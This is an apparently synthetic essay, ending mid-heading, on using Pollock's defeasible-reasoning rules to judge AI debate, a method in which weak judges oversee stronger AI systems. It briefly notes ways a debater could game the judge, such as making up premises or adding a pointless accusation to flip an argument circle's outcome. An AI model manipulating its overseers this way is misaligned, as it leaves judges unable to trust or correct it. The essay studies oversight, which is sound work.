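# Pollock's defeasible reasoning as a judging rule for AI debate

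## AI debate and reasoning that later arguments can overturn

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or for and against a single answer. A judge that knows less than either of them, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check.

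Defeasible reasoning is reasoning that makes a conclusion sensible to accept for now, though further information may overturn it. The American philosopher John Pollock worked on the subject for about four decades. He thought the hardest problem was deciding which conclusions a reasonable person should still believe once people have raised objections to an argument, and objections to those objections. A judge at the end of an AI debate has nearly the same problem, so it is natural to ask whether Pollock's rules would be good rules for the judge.

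### The debate protocol of 2018

Training an AI system to do what people want usually depends on someone who can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues start with tasks where this is easy. A person can label a photograph, so a system can learn by copying the labels. Hardly anyone could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot managed one, and a system can learn from those ratings. Training is harder when people cannot rate the result either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of an AI software engineer that submits large, complex changes to a program. A second AI could look for flaws in the changes, but the human reviewer may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. Someone then has to look for flaws in the criticism, and in the reply to it. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a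 point small enough for the judge to settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of Irving and colleagues' paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

The basic protocol goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
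4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other side's loss, so training pushes each debater towards winning and nothing else.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. This whole procedure is used for training. Afterwards, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument.

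Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them sees no way of changing the judge's mind again and resigns. It matters that the judge doesn't decide when to stop, because the judge could have felt sure after Bob's first answer, and again after Alice's objection, while missing something important.

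The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, the best way to win is to tell the truth and be ready to defend it, and two well-trained debaters would both end up doing that. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. In 2018 they supported it with a toy experiment and an analogy with complexity theory. In the experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to an image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier got 59.4% of digits right from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels that the debaters chose, provided the liar had to name the false digit in advance. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, so this game favors honesty more than an argument in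 words does.

A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the other side's case, even if that case contains a dozen arguments. In competitive debating between people, a side is penalized for every argument it fails to answer. Irving and colleagues want the looser rule because it keeps debates short: a single line of attack and reply stands in for the enormous tree of everything that either side could have said. (For the same reason, a debater who abandons a line, say by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, should lose.) But the rule also means that a competent, honest debater will leave many of the opponent's claims unanswered, so silence is weak evidence of agreement. They do treat silence as evidence in a version for human players, in which each side may reveal one pixel of a photograph to the judge. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green, and Bob does not use his pixel to show otherwise,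 they take that as an admission that Alice is telling the truth. Silence seems to be stronger evidence here because Bob could decisively refute a false claim and has every reason to do so.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduces a later version of the protocol, in which one debater breaks the problem into smaller claims, the other assigns probabilities to them, and the first then chooses which claim to argue further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way for a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers for training. Results with actual judges are uneven. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate, but it made some AI judges more accurate and others less.

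### Reasons and defeaters

*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives the example of an object that looks red. Its looking red is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. If the observer then learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not, it would be unreasonable to go on concluding that the object is red. But the observer has learned nothing to suggest that it is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light.

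A defeasible reason, which Pollock also calls a "prima facie reason", supports its conclusion but can be overturned by further information. Looking red is a defeasible reason to believe that an object is red. A conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion. If an object is red and round, for example, then it is red, so an opponent who rejects the conclusion must also reject the premise. When the reason is defeasible, an opponent can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. *Defeasible Reasoning*, a late overview of Pollock's work, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they have to give up the conclusion, even though it is still true that all the earlier swans were white.

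Pollock calls the information that does this a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater, such as the black swan, is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, such as the red light, is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, but not to believe that the conclusion is false.

The swan example continues almost like a debate transcript. Before the trip to Australia, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. His statement is a rebutting defeater, but it is itself only a defeasible reason, since people do not always tell the truth. Then Simon, whom the listener regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon says nothing about swans, and Herbert may even be right by accident. But Herbert's statement is no longer a reason to doubt that all swans are white, so the original belief is justified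 again. Rebuttal works in both directions here, because the evidence that all swans are white also counts against what Herbert said. Undercutting works in only one direction, because Herbert's statement about swans gives no reason to doubt what Simon said about him.

Alice makes the same sort of move in the vacation debate. Her remark about the passport is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think that Bali is the wrong choice, however warm it is. If she had replied instead that Bob took his temperatures from a hotel brochure, that would have been an undercutting defeater, because it would have weakened his evidence that Bali is warm without showing that it isn't.

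Some debates end in a conclusive step. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to a single inference that the judge can check by logic without knowing what the technical terms mean. But they also mention the question of whether to interview a job candidate, given a résumé and links to past work, and narrowing that dispute will not turn the evidence into a proof. Pollock thought that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics contains defeasible steps. For arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if someone has overstated its strength. They also say that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that experiments are needed to find out whether debates of this kind work.

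### Pollock and OSCAR

Pollock (1940–2009) spent most of his career at the University of Arizona and worked mainly on the theory of knowledge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the idea of defeasibility in the late 1940s, and Roderick Chisholm brought it into the theory of knowledge in 1957. Pollock added the distinction between rebutting and undercutting in 1970, and later a formal account of how arguments defeat one another. According to Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he was the first philosopher working within philosophy to outline an adequate framework for this. He had the idea in 1979 but did not publish it for years because, he later explained, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested."

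Pollock implemented his theory in a computer program called OSCAR. He believed that philosophers who test their theories from an armchair can handle only simple examples, and often get even those wrong, so he wanted a machine that could test the theory on complicated ones. The OSCAR Project aimed to produce a general theory of rational thought and an artificial agent that implements it. Pollock wrote most of the code himself, in the programming language Common Lisp. He had enormous ambitions for the program (his 1995 book is subtitled *A Blueprint for How to Build a Person*), but it could do much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* prints its solution to a hard textbook exercise in logic, which took less than a tenth of a second, but also notes that the program never got beyond elementary logic. Work on OSCAR stopped after Pollock's death, and Kevin O'Neill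 later revived it. OSCAR is useful to anyone who wants to judge debates because its rules are exact enough for a machine to run. Pollock kept revising those rules, and he was still rejecting parts of his earlier theory in his last papers.

Prakken and Horty remark in a footnote that "Pollock never studied argumentation-based dialogue". Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* distinguishes systems that work out which conclusions follow from a given body of information, which may be incomplete or inconsistent, from systems that model argument as a verbal exchange between parties trying to resolve a difference of opinion. Pollock built only the first kind. All the arguments in his systems belong to one reasoner, who has no motive to hide a defeater, whereas debaters do have one. Pollock also took the starting premises as given and left no room for attacks on them, but a debater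 can make a premise up. Using his theory to judge debates therefore extends it, and its record as an account of solitary reasoning does not show that the extension works.

Extending defeasible reasoning to AI debate is still plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Hart was thinking about courts, where a judge has to decide on the incomplete set of facts that the two parties choose to present. The judge of an AI debate is in the same position. Later writers have also applied defeasible argument to exchanges between language models. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, give each model an explicit graph of its beliefs and let the other models attack it, using a classification that adds attacks on premises to Pollock's two kinds of defeater. They want models to refine their beliefs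 on questions where better reasoning could defeat any position, rather than to help a weak judge find a correct answer.

### Verdicts, further debate and truth

Someone who applies Pollock's theory to a debate might want it to predict the judge's verdict, predict which arguments would survive further debate, or identify the arguments whose conclusions are true. These goals are easy to confuse, and a variation on the red light example shows how they differ. Suppose Alice argues that an object is red because it looks red in a photograph, and Bob, who knows that the photographer used a red lamp, fails to mention it. Alice's argument is undefeated in the debate so far. The judge may still vote against it, perhaps because Bob is more fluent. Another round might bring up the lamp, which would defeat the argument. Even then, the object may be red, because the lamp undermines Alice's reason for thinking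 so without showing that the object is some other color.

Whether Pollock's theory predicts verdicts depends on how judges behave. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may have no reply that works. Such a judge will depart from Pollock's rules, and only experiments can show how often this happens. If it happens often, the rules predict verdicts poorly, but they might still be good advice for judges.

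Predicting what would survive further debate requires a judgment about arguments that nobody has made yet. Pollock distinguishes a conclusion that is justified, given the reasoning done so far, from one that is warranted, meaning that it would still stand once all possible relevant reasoning was complete. A transcript by itself can establish only that a conclusion is justified. Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate has gone on long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement and seeing whether it has stopped changing. This is worth doing, but the judge's opinion can settle before anyone has raised the decisive objection.

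Pollock's rules determine what it is reasonable to believe given certain premises, and reasonable beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that the rules have no basis except Pollock's intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to particular cases. If Spohn is right, any tendency of surviving arguments to be true must come from something else, such as the debaters' incentives or the quality of the premises. Premises are a particular weakness in a debate. When a document or an image is too large for the judge to take in, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, but they insist that this works only if the debaters cannot lie about what they reveal. They point out that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.

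## How Pollock's rules decide which arguments are undefeated

Suppose that a company's website goes down, and Alice and Bob argue in front of a judge about the cause:

- A1 (Alice): The software update caused the outage, because the outage began two minutes later.
- B1 (Bob): A power fault struck in the same minutes, so the timing is no reason to blame the update.
- A2 (Alice): The log that records the fault uses another time zone, so the fault came hours earlier.

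B1 undercuts A1, because it makes the timing poor evidence against the update. A2 undercuts B1, because a log entry in another time zone is no evidence that the fault struck when Bob thinks it did. (Alice's last few words also contradict Bob's claim about the time of the fault, so strictly speaking the two of them rebut each other as well. This makes no difference while all the arguments are equally strong, because the point about the time zone has already removed Bob's evidence.)

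In the argument graph, each of the three arguments is a step resting on a premise, and defeat links run from B1 to A1 and from A2 to B1. Under one simple rule, an argument stands if everything that defeats it falls, and it falls if something that stands defeats it. Without A2, B1 would stand and A1 would fall. But nothing defeats A2, so A2 stands, B1 falls, and A1 stands. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, calls this reinstatement. The rule gives no clear answer when two arguments defeat each other, because each stands if the other falls and neither can be settled first. Pollock published several sets of rules for such cases, and they do not always give the same results.

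### The levels of 1987

Pollock's first published rules, from 1987, go through the arguments in rounds called levels. Prakken and Horty present them roughly like this:

1. At level 0, every argument is in unless it is self-defeating, meaning that one of its steps defeats another. Self-defeating arguments are never in.
2. At level n+1, an argument is in if no argument that was in at level n defeats it.
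3. An argument is ultimately undefeated if there is some level from which it is always in.

The outage example settles down at level 2:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A2: A1 | in | out | in |
| With A2: B1 | in | out | out |
| With A2: A2 | in | in | in |
| Without A2: A1 | in | out | out |
| Without A2: B1 | in | in | in |

At level 1, A1 is out because B1 defeats it, and B1 is out because A2 defeats it. At level 2, A1 is in again because its only defeater, B1, was out at level 1. A1 and A2 are ultimately undefeated. If Alice never mentions the time zone, B1 is ultimately undefeated instead.

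Pollock illustrates a tie with a disagreement about the weather. Smith says that it is raining, and Jones, who is just as reliable, says that it is fine and sunny. Both arguments are in at level 0. Each defeats the other, so both are out at level 1. Neither then has a defeater that is in, so both are in again at level 2, and they alternate this way forever. Neither argument is ultimately undefeated, a result Pollock calls collective defeat, and a listener with no other evidence should believe neither speaker.

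Some AI researchers have defended programs that choose one side of a tie at random, arguing that doing something is better than doing nothing. Pollock replies that they are confusing what to believe with what to do. If two picnic sites look equally good, picking one at random is fine. If a doctor has equally good evidence for two diseases, and the wrong treatment could make the patient much worse, it may be better to wait. A doctor who had already settled the tie at random and believed the result could not tell that waiting might be better. So Pollock wants the reasoner to record the tie first and then decide how to act on it. In AI debate, the judge normally has to name a winner, but naming a winner is an action, so a judge can do it in a tie without believing the winner's answer.

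Collective defeat can involve any number of arguments. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is a very good reason to think that any given ticket will lose. But one of them has to win, so the arguments about the different tickets defeat one another, and Pollock concludes that nobody should believe of any ticket that it will lose. Other philosophers find this too strict. Pollock answers that someone who really believed that a ticket would lose should refuse to buy it at any price, yet a dollar is an excellent price for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars. (He wants the opposite verdict in the similar paradox of the preface, about a careful author whose long book almost certainly contains a mistake somewhere.)

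### The status assignments of 1994 and 1995

In 1994 Pollock replaced the levels with a method that looks at every consistent way of settling the conflicts, and he kept it in his 1995 book. It labels single steps of reasoning, not whole arguments. A partial status assignment gives some or all of the steps the label "undefeated" or "defeated", and it has to obey three clauses:

1. A step gets "undefeated" if nothing defeats it or any of the steps behind it.
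2. A step gets "undefeated" if and only if all the steps it directly rests on have "undefeated" and all the steps that defeat it have "defeated".
3. A step gets "defeated" if and only if some step it directly rests on has "defeated", or some step that defeats it has "undefeated".

A partial status assignment is full if no more steps can be labeled consistently, even if some remain blank. A step is undefeated if it is labeled "undefeated" in every full assignment, defeated outright if in none, and provisionally defeated if in only some.

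In the outage example, clause 1 makes the premises and A2 undefeated. Clause 3 then makes B1 defeated, and clause 2 makes A1 undefeated. No step allowed a choice, so this is the only status assignment. A1 and A2 are therefore undefeated, and B1 is defeated outright. Without A2, B1 is undefeated and A1 is defeated outright. The levels gave the same results.

The Smith and Jones example has two status assignments, one in which it is raining and one in which it isn't, so both of their claims are provisionally defeated. Pollock distinguishes this from outright defeat because a provisionally defeated step can still affect other steps. Suppose that one engineer says the fault log uses another time zone, and an equally reliable engineer says it uses local time. If the first engineer is right, B1 is defeated and A1 is undefeated, and if the second is right, the statuses are reversed. The tie between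 the engineers therefore leaves B1 and A1 provisionally defeated as well, even though neither engineer said anything about the update.

### Arguments that defeat themselves

Pollock gave up his earlier rules because of self-defeating arguments. In *Self-Defeating Arguments*, he found that such arguments threatened to defeat almost all defeasible reasoning.

In the simplest case, Smith says that it is raining and Jones says that it is not. In standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so someone could combine the two claims to derive that the update did not cause the outage, which is a rebutting defeater for A1. If this absurd argument were only provisionally defeated, it could still block A1, and similar arguments could block every other defeasible conclusion. One disagreement about the weather would then leave almost nothing to believe. Status assignments prevent this because each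 one labels either Smith's claim or Jones's claim "defeated". No assignment labels both "undefeated", so the argument that depends on both is defeated outright.

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, says that a variation on the lottery led him to the new method. A newspaper describes a fair lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will probably lose. But if they all lose, the lottery was not as the newspaper described it, so the reader seems to have an argument against the newspaper's report. His 1987 rules let this argument cast doubt on the report. On the 1994 rules, every status assignment rejects the claim that some particular ticket will lose, so none accepts the claim that they all will, and the report is undefeated. (Prakken and Horty's version of the 1987 rules already keeps self-defeating arguments from interfering in the weather case,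 whereas Pollock says that his old rules got it wrong. The two accounts agree that the old treatment of self-defeat was inadequate.)

Excluding self-defeating arguments does not solve the whole problem. In another of Pollock's examples, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, and Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. Robert's word is a reason to think the elephant looks pink, and its looking pink is a reason to think it is pink. But if it is pink, Robert is unreliable, which undercuts the inference from his word to how the elephant looks. A listener who rejected only the conclusion that Robert is unreliable now would still believe that the elephant is pink and that pink elephants make Robert unreliable, and the rejected conclusion follows from those two beliefs.

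Under the 1994 rules, the steps in this circle are labeled neither "defeated" nor "undefeated". If the first step were undefeated, the last step would be undefeated too and would defeat it. If the first step were defeated, the last step would be defeated too, and nothing would be left to defeat the first. Since no assignment labels these steps "undefeated", the listener should not believe that the elephant looks pink.

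Prakken and Horty add an example that matters more for judging testimony. A witness, John, says that he is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim. On their version of the 1987 rules, his statement about the suspect stands, because the only argument against his credibility is self-defeating. The 1994 rules leave that statement blank, so nobody should believe it. This seems right, but it means that the three statuses don't show whether a defeated step still blocks other steps. The argument about John's credibility does so here, even though it is blank in every assignment and therefore counts as defeated outright. A judge who wants to know whether a failed objection has this effect has to look at the assignments themselves.

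These rules do not remove the problem entirely. Prakken and Horty report Martin Caminada's 2005 result that if two contradictory arguments each contain a self-defeating argument like John's, the contradiction between them can again block any conclusion.

### Witnesses who discredit one another

Witnesses can also create this kind of circle by discrediting each other. In an example from Prakken and Horty, Albert says that Bob is unreliable, and Bob says the same of Albert. Albert also says that the suspect hit the victim, while Donald, whom nobody has called unreliable, says that the suspect did not. In some status assignments, Albert's accusation against Bob stands, and his statement about the suspect can stand too. In others, Bob's accusation stands, which discredits Albert and leaves Donald unopposed. Albert's and Donald's statements about the suspect are therefore both provisionally defeated,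 and the judge should believe neither.

Now suppose that there are three accusers. Albert says that Bob is unreliable, Bob says that Carole is, and Carole says that Albert is. If Albert's accusation is undefeated, Bob's is defeated, so Carole's is undefeated, and Albert's must then be defeated. If Albert's accusation is defeated, the same reasoning makes it undefeated. All three accusations therefore stay blank. Albert's statement about the suspect can no longer be undefeated, because that would require Carole's accusation to be defeated. In the only status assignment left, Donald's statement is undefeated and defeats Albert's. So whether the judge should believe Donald depends on whether the number of people accusing one another is odd or even.

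Pollock wrote in 2001 that this difference "has always bothered me", and in 2009 he revised his rules again to remove it, drawing on a method from the 2001 paper. When a step has defeaters that depend on the step itself, Pollock temporarily removes the defeat links that close the circle. He then calculates the strength of the step and its defeaters in the simpler graph. The step survives only if it is stronger than all of them. When accusations form a circle, breaking it leaves each one with an equally strong defeater, so they all fail, whether there are two or three. Under the 2001 version of the method, Albert and Donald therefore tie in both cases.

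Bench-Capon, in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, thinks nothing needed fixing. An even circle is a dilemma because a listener can believe Albert or Bob, but not both. An odd circle is a paradox like "this sentence is false", because believing any of the witnesses leads to a reason not to believe that witness. On this view, the three accusers have ruined their own credibility on every subject, so it is natural to believe an outsider such as Donald. With two accusers, Albert might be the honest one, so Donald has a real opponent. Bench-Capon admits that this is an argument, not a proof. He also says that his intuitions come mainly from law, where courts have to decide for one party, and that people in other fields may have different ones.

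Bench-Capon's explanation makes the difference between even and odd circles seem less arbitrary. Still, it is hard to see why one more accuser should raise Donald's standing when the judge has learned nothing new about the suspect. In an AI debate, this difference might also give a debater a reason to add an otherwise pointless accusation, just so that an even circle becomes odd.

### Dung's semantics and the cost of computing them

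In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published a framework that contains only a set of arguments and a record of which ones defeat which, without representing what is inside each argument. It let researchers compare systems built in different ways, and Prakken describes it as the generally accepted formal foundation of the field. Dung called a rule for picking out acceptable arguments a semantics, and two of his semantics match Pollock's rules.

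Grounded semantics starts with an empty set of arguments, adds every argument that the set defends, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. A set defends an argument if it contains a defeater for each of that argument's defeaters. In the outage example, the first round adds A2, since it has no defeaters. The second adds A1, because A2 defeats B1. The third adds nothing. The result, called the grounded extension, is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

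Prakken and Horty define preferred semantics by labeling each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument is "in" if all its defeaters are "out", "out" if at least one of its defeaters is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. A labeling is preferred if no other permitted labeling keeps all its "in" arguments and adds more. The grounded labeling has as few "in" arguments as possible.

Dung proved that the 1987 rules are equivalent to grounded semantics as long as there are no self-defeating arguments. Hadassa Jakobovits later proved that the 1994 rules are equivalent to preferred semantics, with Pollock's blank steps corresponding to undecided arguments. So under the 1994 rules, a step is undefeated exactly when every preferred labeling labels it "in".

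When a graph has no circles, both semantics give the same answer. The simplest such graph is a chain, in which each argument defeats the one before it. Bench-Capon points out that if you count from the argument that nobody attacks, only the odd-numbered arguments are undefeated. So if Alice and Bob take turns undercutting each other's latest argument, whoever speaks last wins. But equally strong rebuttals defeat each other, which creates a circle, and a debate between opposing answers will often contain such rebuttals.

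When there are circles, the two semantics can give different results for an important argument. Suppose that the company is in New York. One engineer says that the fault log uses London time, and an equally reliable engineer says that it uses Tokyo time. The engineers contradict each other, but if either is right, Bob has misread the log. There are two preferred labelings, one for each engineer. Both label B1 out and therefore A1 in, so A1 is undefeated under the 1994 rules. Grounded semantics accepts none of the arguments, because each has a defeater. The 1994 answer seems better here, because the judge can't tell which time zone the log uses but has good reason to think that it isn't the local one.

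The 1994 rules can take much longer to compute than grounded semantics. Bench-Capon describes a simple procedure for grounded semantics: accept every argument that nothing attacks, delete those arguments and everything they attack, and repeat. Each round removes at least one argument, so a graph with n arguments needs at most n rounds, and a computer can easily handle thousands of arguments.

For preferred semantics, the obvious procedure is to try every way of labeling the graph. Each step can be undefeated, defeated or blank, so n steps allow 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 steps. Pollock gives a smaller count, 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which still roughly doubles with each extra step. OSCAR first fills in all the labels that follow from the ones it already has, tries alternatives only when no more follow, and abandons them as soon as they lead to a contradiction. For the outage example, it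 wouldn't have to try any. But graphs with many ties are still difficult for a program that lists every status assignment, because twenty separate disagreements like the one between Smith and Jones produce more than a million of them.

If no argument is self-defeating, every argument that grounded semantics accepts is also undefeated under the 1994 rules. A program could therefore run the faster grounded procedure first and use the slower 1994 procedure only for the remaining arguments. Most of the computing time would then depend on the number of unresolved ties rather than the length of the debate.

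### How strong an argument is

So far all the arguments have been equally strong. Pollock's weakest-link rule gives an argument the strength of its weakest premise or step. In 1994 and 1995 he combined it with the condition that a defeater works only if it is at least as strong as its target, and a weaker one has no effect.

Suppose that A1 has strength 5 on an arbitrary scale. Bob's evidence that a power fault occurred has strength 8, but the step from there to doubting Alice's evidence has strength 6, so B1 has strength 6. If A2 has strength 4, it is too weak to defeat B1, and B1 defeats A1 just as if Alice had never mentioned the time zone. If A2 has strength 6, it defeats B1 outright, and A1 keeps its full strength of 5. The outcome depends on whether A2 reaches 6, so it matters who assigns the strengths.

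Pollock holds that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise, and he extends the rule to defeasible arguments by treating each defeasible step as one more premise. Treating strengths as probabilities and multiplying them may seem more natural, but Pollock objects that this would make it impossible to draw conclusions from many uncertain premises. An engineer designing a bridge may use 100 independent measurements, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, but the engineer does not hesitate to calculate the size of a girder from them. The bridge may not be the best example, because engineers leave safety margins so that a few wrong measurements won't matter. Pollock's rule also means that an argument with a hundred steps of strength 6 is no weaker than an argument with one such step.

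*Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) describes Pollock's principle as so restrictive that most ways of assigning strength violate it, and proposes a looser one, on which an argument can be weaker than its weakest link but never stronger. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) also defines a last-link principle, which compares arguments by the last defeasible rules they use. According to *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022), Prakken argues that legal reasoning works this way. The choice of principle could change the result of a debate, because an argument with a weak early step and a strong final one does badly on Pollock's rule and well on the last-link principle.

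Pollock also denies that separate arguments for the same conclusion add up. When Brown and Smith both say that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, the effect of their agreement depends, according to Pollock, on their community. Agreement makes a report more likely to be true where people speak independently, but less likely where they tend to back each other up only when they are lying. The agreement is therefore a single new reason, based on how often reports are true when two people agree on them, and not the sum of two old ones. Without such a reason, a conclusion with several undefeated arguments is as strong as the best of them, so a debater doesn't strengthen an answer by adding weaker arguments for it.

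By 2001 Pollock no longer thought that weak defeaters have no effect. His main example is a lottery with ten tickets, in which ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and each of the others has about one chance in nine. It is reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose. There is also an argument that ticket 1 will win, because one ticket has to win and each of the others will probably lose, but its steps are fairly weak. Now suppose there are thousands of tickets and ticket 1 is only somewhat less likely to win than each of the others. The argument that ticket 1 will win is much stronger in this case, because each of the others is very likely to lose. It may still be reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, but the belief seems less well justified than before.

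Pollock therefore lets a weaker defeater reduce the strength of its target. If an argument has strength x and its defeater has strength y, what remains is x − y, or zero if y is at least as large as x. He derives subtraction from the assumption that adding the same amount to the strengths of both the argument and its defeater should make no difference. By that assumption, an argument of strength x with a defeater of strength y is equivalent to one of strength x − y with no defeater. The lotteries are good evidence that weak defeaters matter, but they do not show that subtraction is the right measure of their effect.

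With the strengths used earlier, A2 now reduces B1 from 6 to 2, and B1, now at 2, reduces A1 from 5 to 3. Alice's claim about the update therefore survives, although it was defeated under the 1995 rules. The new rules also allow two objections to defeat an argument together when neither is strong enough alone. For example, if Bob has an undercutting defeater and a separate rebutting defeater, each of strength 3, together they reduce A1 to zero. Pollock normally counts only the stronger of two undercutting defeaters, so two of strength 3 would not add up in this way.

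The change also affects ties between equally strong arguments. On the 1994 rules, a tie between two engineers about the log's time zone leaves both A1 and B1 provisionally defeated. On the 2001 rules, the engineers' arguments reduce each other's strength to zero, so neither affects B1, which keeps its full strength, and Bob wins. Pollock was not sure that tied arguments should lose all their influence. He imagines that Smith and Jones have heard the same weather forecast but disagree about whether it predicted rain, while a third person has heard a different forecast that predicted no rain. On the 2001 rules, the third person should believe that it won't rain. Pollock was inclined to agree but did not find it obvious, and when he raised such cases at a workshop at the University of Georgia, the participants could not agree. Prakken and Horty report that in 2007 he was convinced that his 1995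 treatment of strength was wrong, but said only that the newer one, or something close to it, might be correct. He had not yet built the newer treatment into OSCAR.

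## Turning a debate transcript into a graph of arguments

Pollock's rules apply to a graph of arguments, so a person or a language model must first read the debate transcript and draw the graph. This is a large part of judging, and Pollock's theory offers little help with it because it describes a single reasoner who already knows which of its own thoughts support which.

### From prose to links

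Researchers call this task argument mining. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: cut the text into separate arguments, classify each piece (as a premise or a claim, for example), identify which pieces are related, and label each relation as support or attack. Pollock's rules also require someone to decide whether each attack rebuts or undercuts, whether it succeeds, and how strong every reason is.

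Even dividing the transcript into separate arguments is harder than it looks. In the outage debate, Bob's argument B1 contains a claim of fact, that a power fault struck in the same minutes, and an inference from it, that the timing is no reason to blame the update. Alice's point about the time zone, A2, removes Bob's evidence for when the fault happened, but not his evidence that it happened. If all of B1 is a single node in the graph, A2 defeats the whole of it. Bob could then no longer cite the fault to explain, say, some damaged equipment, even though nobody has disputed that it happened.

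Finding the links is even harder, because debaters rarely say what they are attacking. Bob, for example, doesn't say "this undercuts your inference" when he mentions the power fault. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested automatic methods on a BBC discussion programme, Reddit threads about the 2016 US presidential debates, and conversations between players of a mystery game. The main difficulty was identifying the relations between statements, largely because people leave them implicit. In the Reddit threads, about a quarter of the related statements were at least three sentences apart. The language models tested were fairly small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

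People also disagree about the links, so some exchanges may have no single correct graph. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), experts in European Union politics labeled 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither. Two experts labeled each pair, and overall they agreed 76.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels for 74% of the pairs, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

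Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on a convention. Pollock's rule (1994, 1995) requires every defeater, whether it rebuts or undercuts, to be at least as strong as its target. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a program for exploring arguments that applies this requirement only to rebuttals, so undercutting always succeeds. The program also lets people rebut a conclusion that follows by strict logic. Pollock would require them to attack an earlier step in the argument, but an earlier experiment found that allowing such rebuttals is closer to how people evaluate arguments.

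Each argument also needs a strength. The study of the European Parliament gave every speaker's argument the same starting score, 0.2, because that had worked reasonably well in early trials. Alfano and colleagues ask a language model for strengths, then adjust them using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. This captures how confident the model was when it extracted the argument, not how good the argument is.

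### How one error changes the result

In the outage example, B1 attacks A1 and A2 attacks B1. Even with only these two attacks, small mistakes in drawing the graph can change the result. Suppose A1 has strength 5 and every step of B1 and A2 has strength 6. In the correct graph, A2 undercuts B1, so Alice's claim about the update survives.

The person drawing the graph could easily miss the link from A2 to B1, because Alice mentions neither the update nor the outage in her remark about time zones. B1 would then have no defeater, and A1 would lose. If they noticed only that Alice and Bob disagree about when the fault happened, they would draw a mutual rebuttal instead of an undercutting attack, and the two equally strong arguments would tie. They might also draw every link correctly but give B1 a strength of 7 because Bob writes well, which would leave A2 too weak to defeat it.

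| Graph | Status of A1 under the 1995 rule | Strength of A1 under the 2001 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | undefeated | 5 |
| Link from A2 to B1 missing | defeated outright | 0 |
| A2 and B1 only rebut each other | provisionally defeated | 5 |
| B1 has strength 7 instead of 6 | defeated outright | 4 |

The 2001 rule handles the inflated strength much better because it subtracts a defeater's strength from its target's. One extra point for B1 lowers A1's strength by one point instead of reducing it to nothing. If undercutting always succeeds, as in *ABDA-NL*, the inflated strength makes no difference. But no rule for combining strengths can make up for a missing link, because the graph then doesn't include Alice's reply to Bob.

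### Facts that a debater makes up

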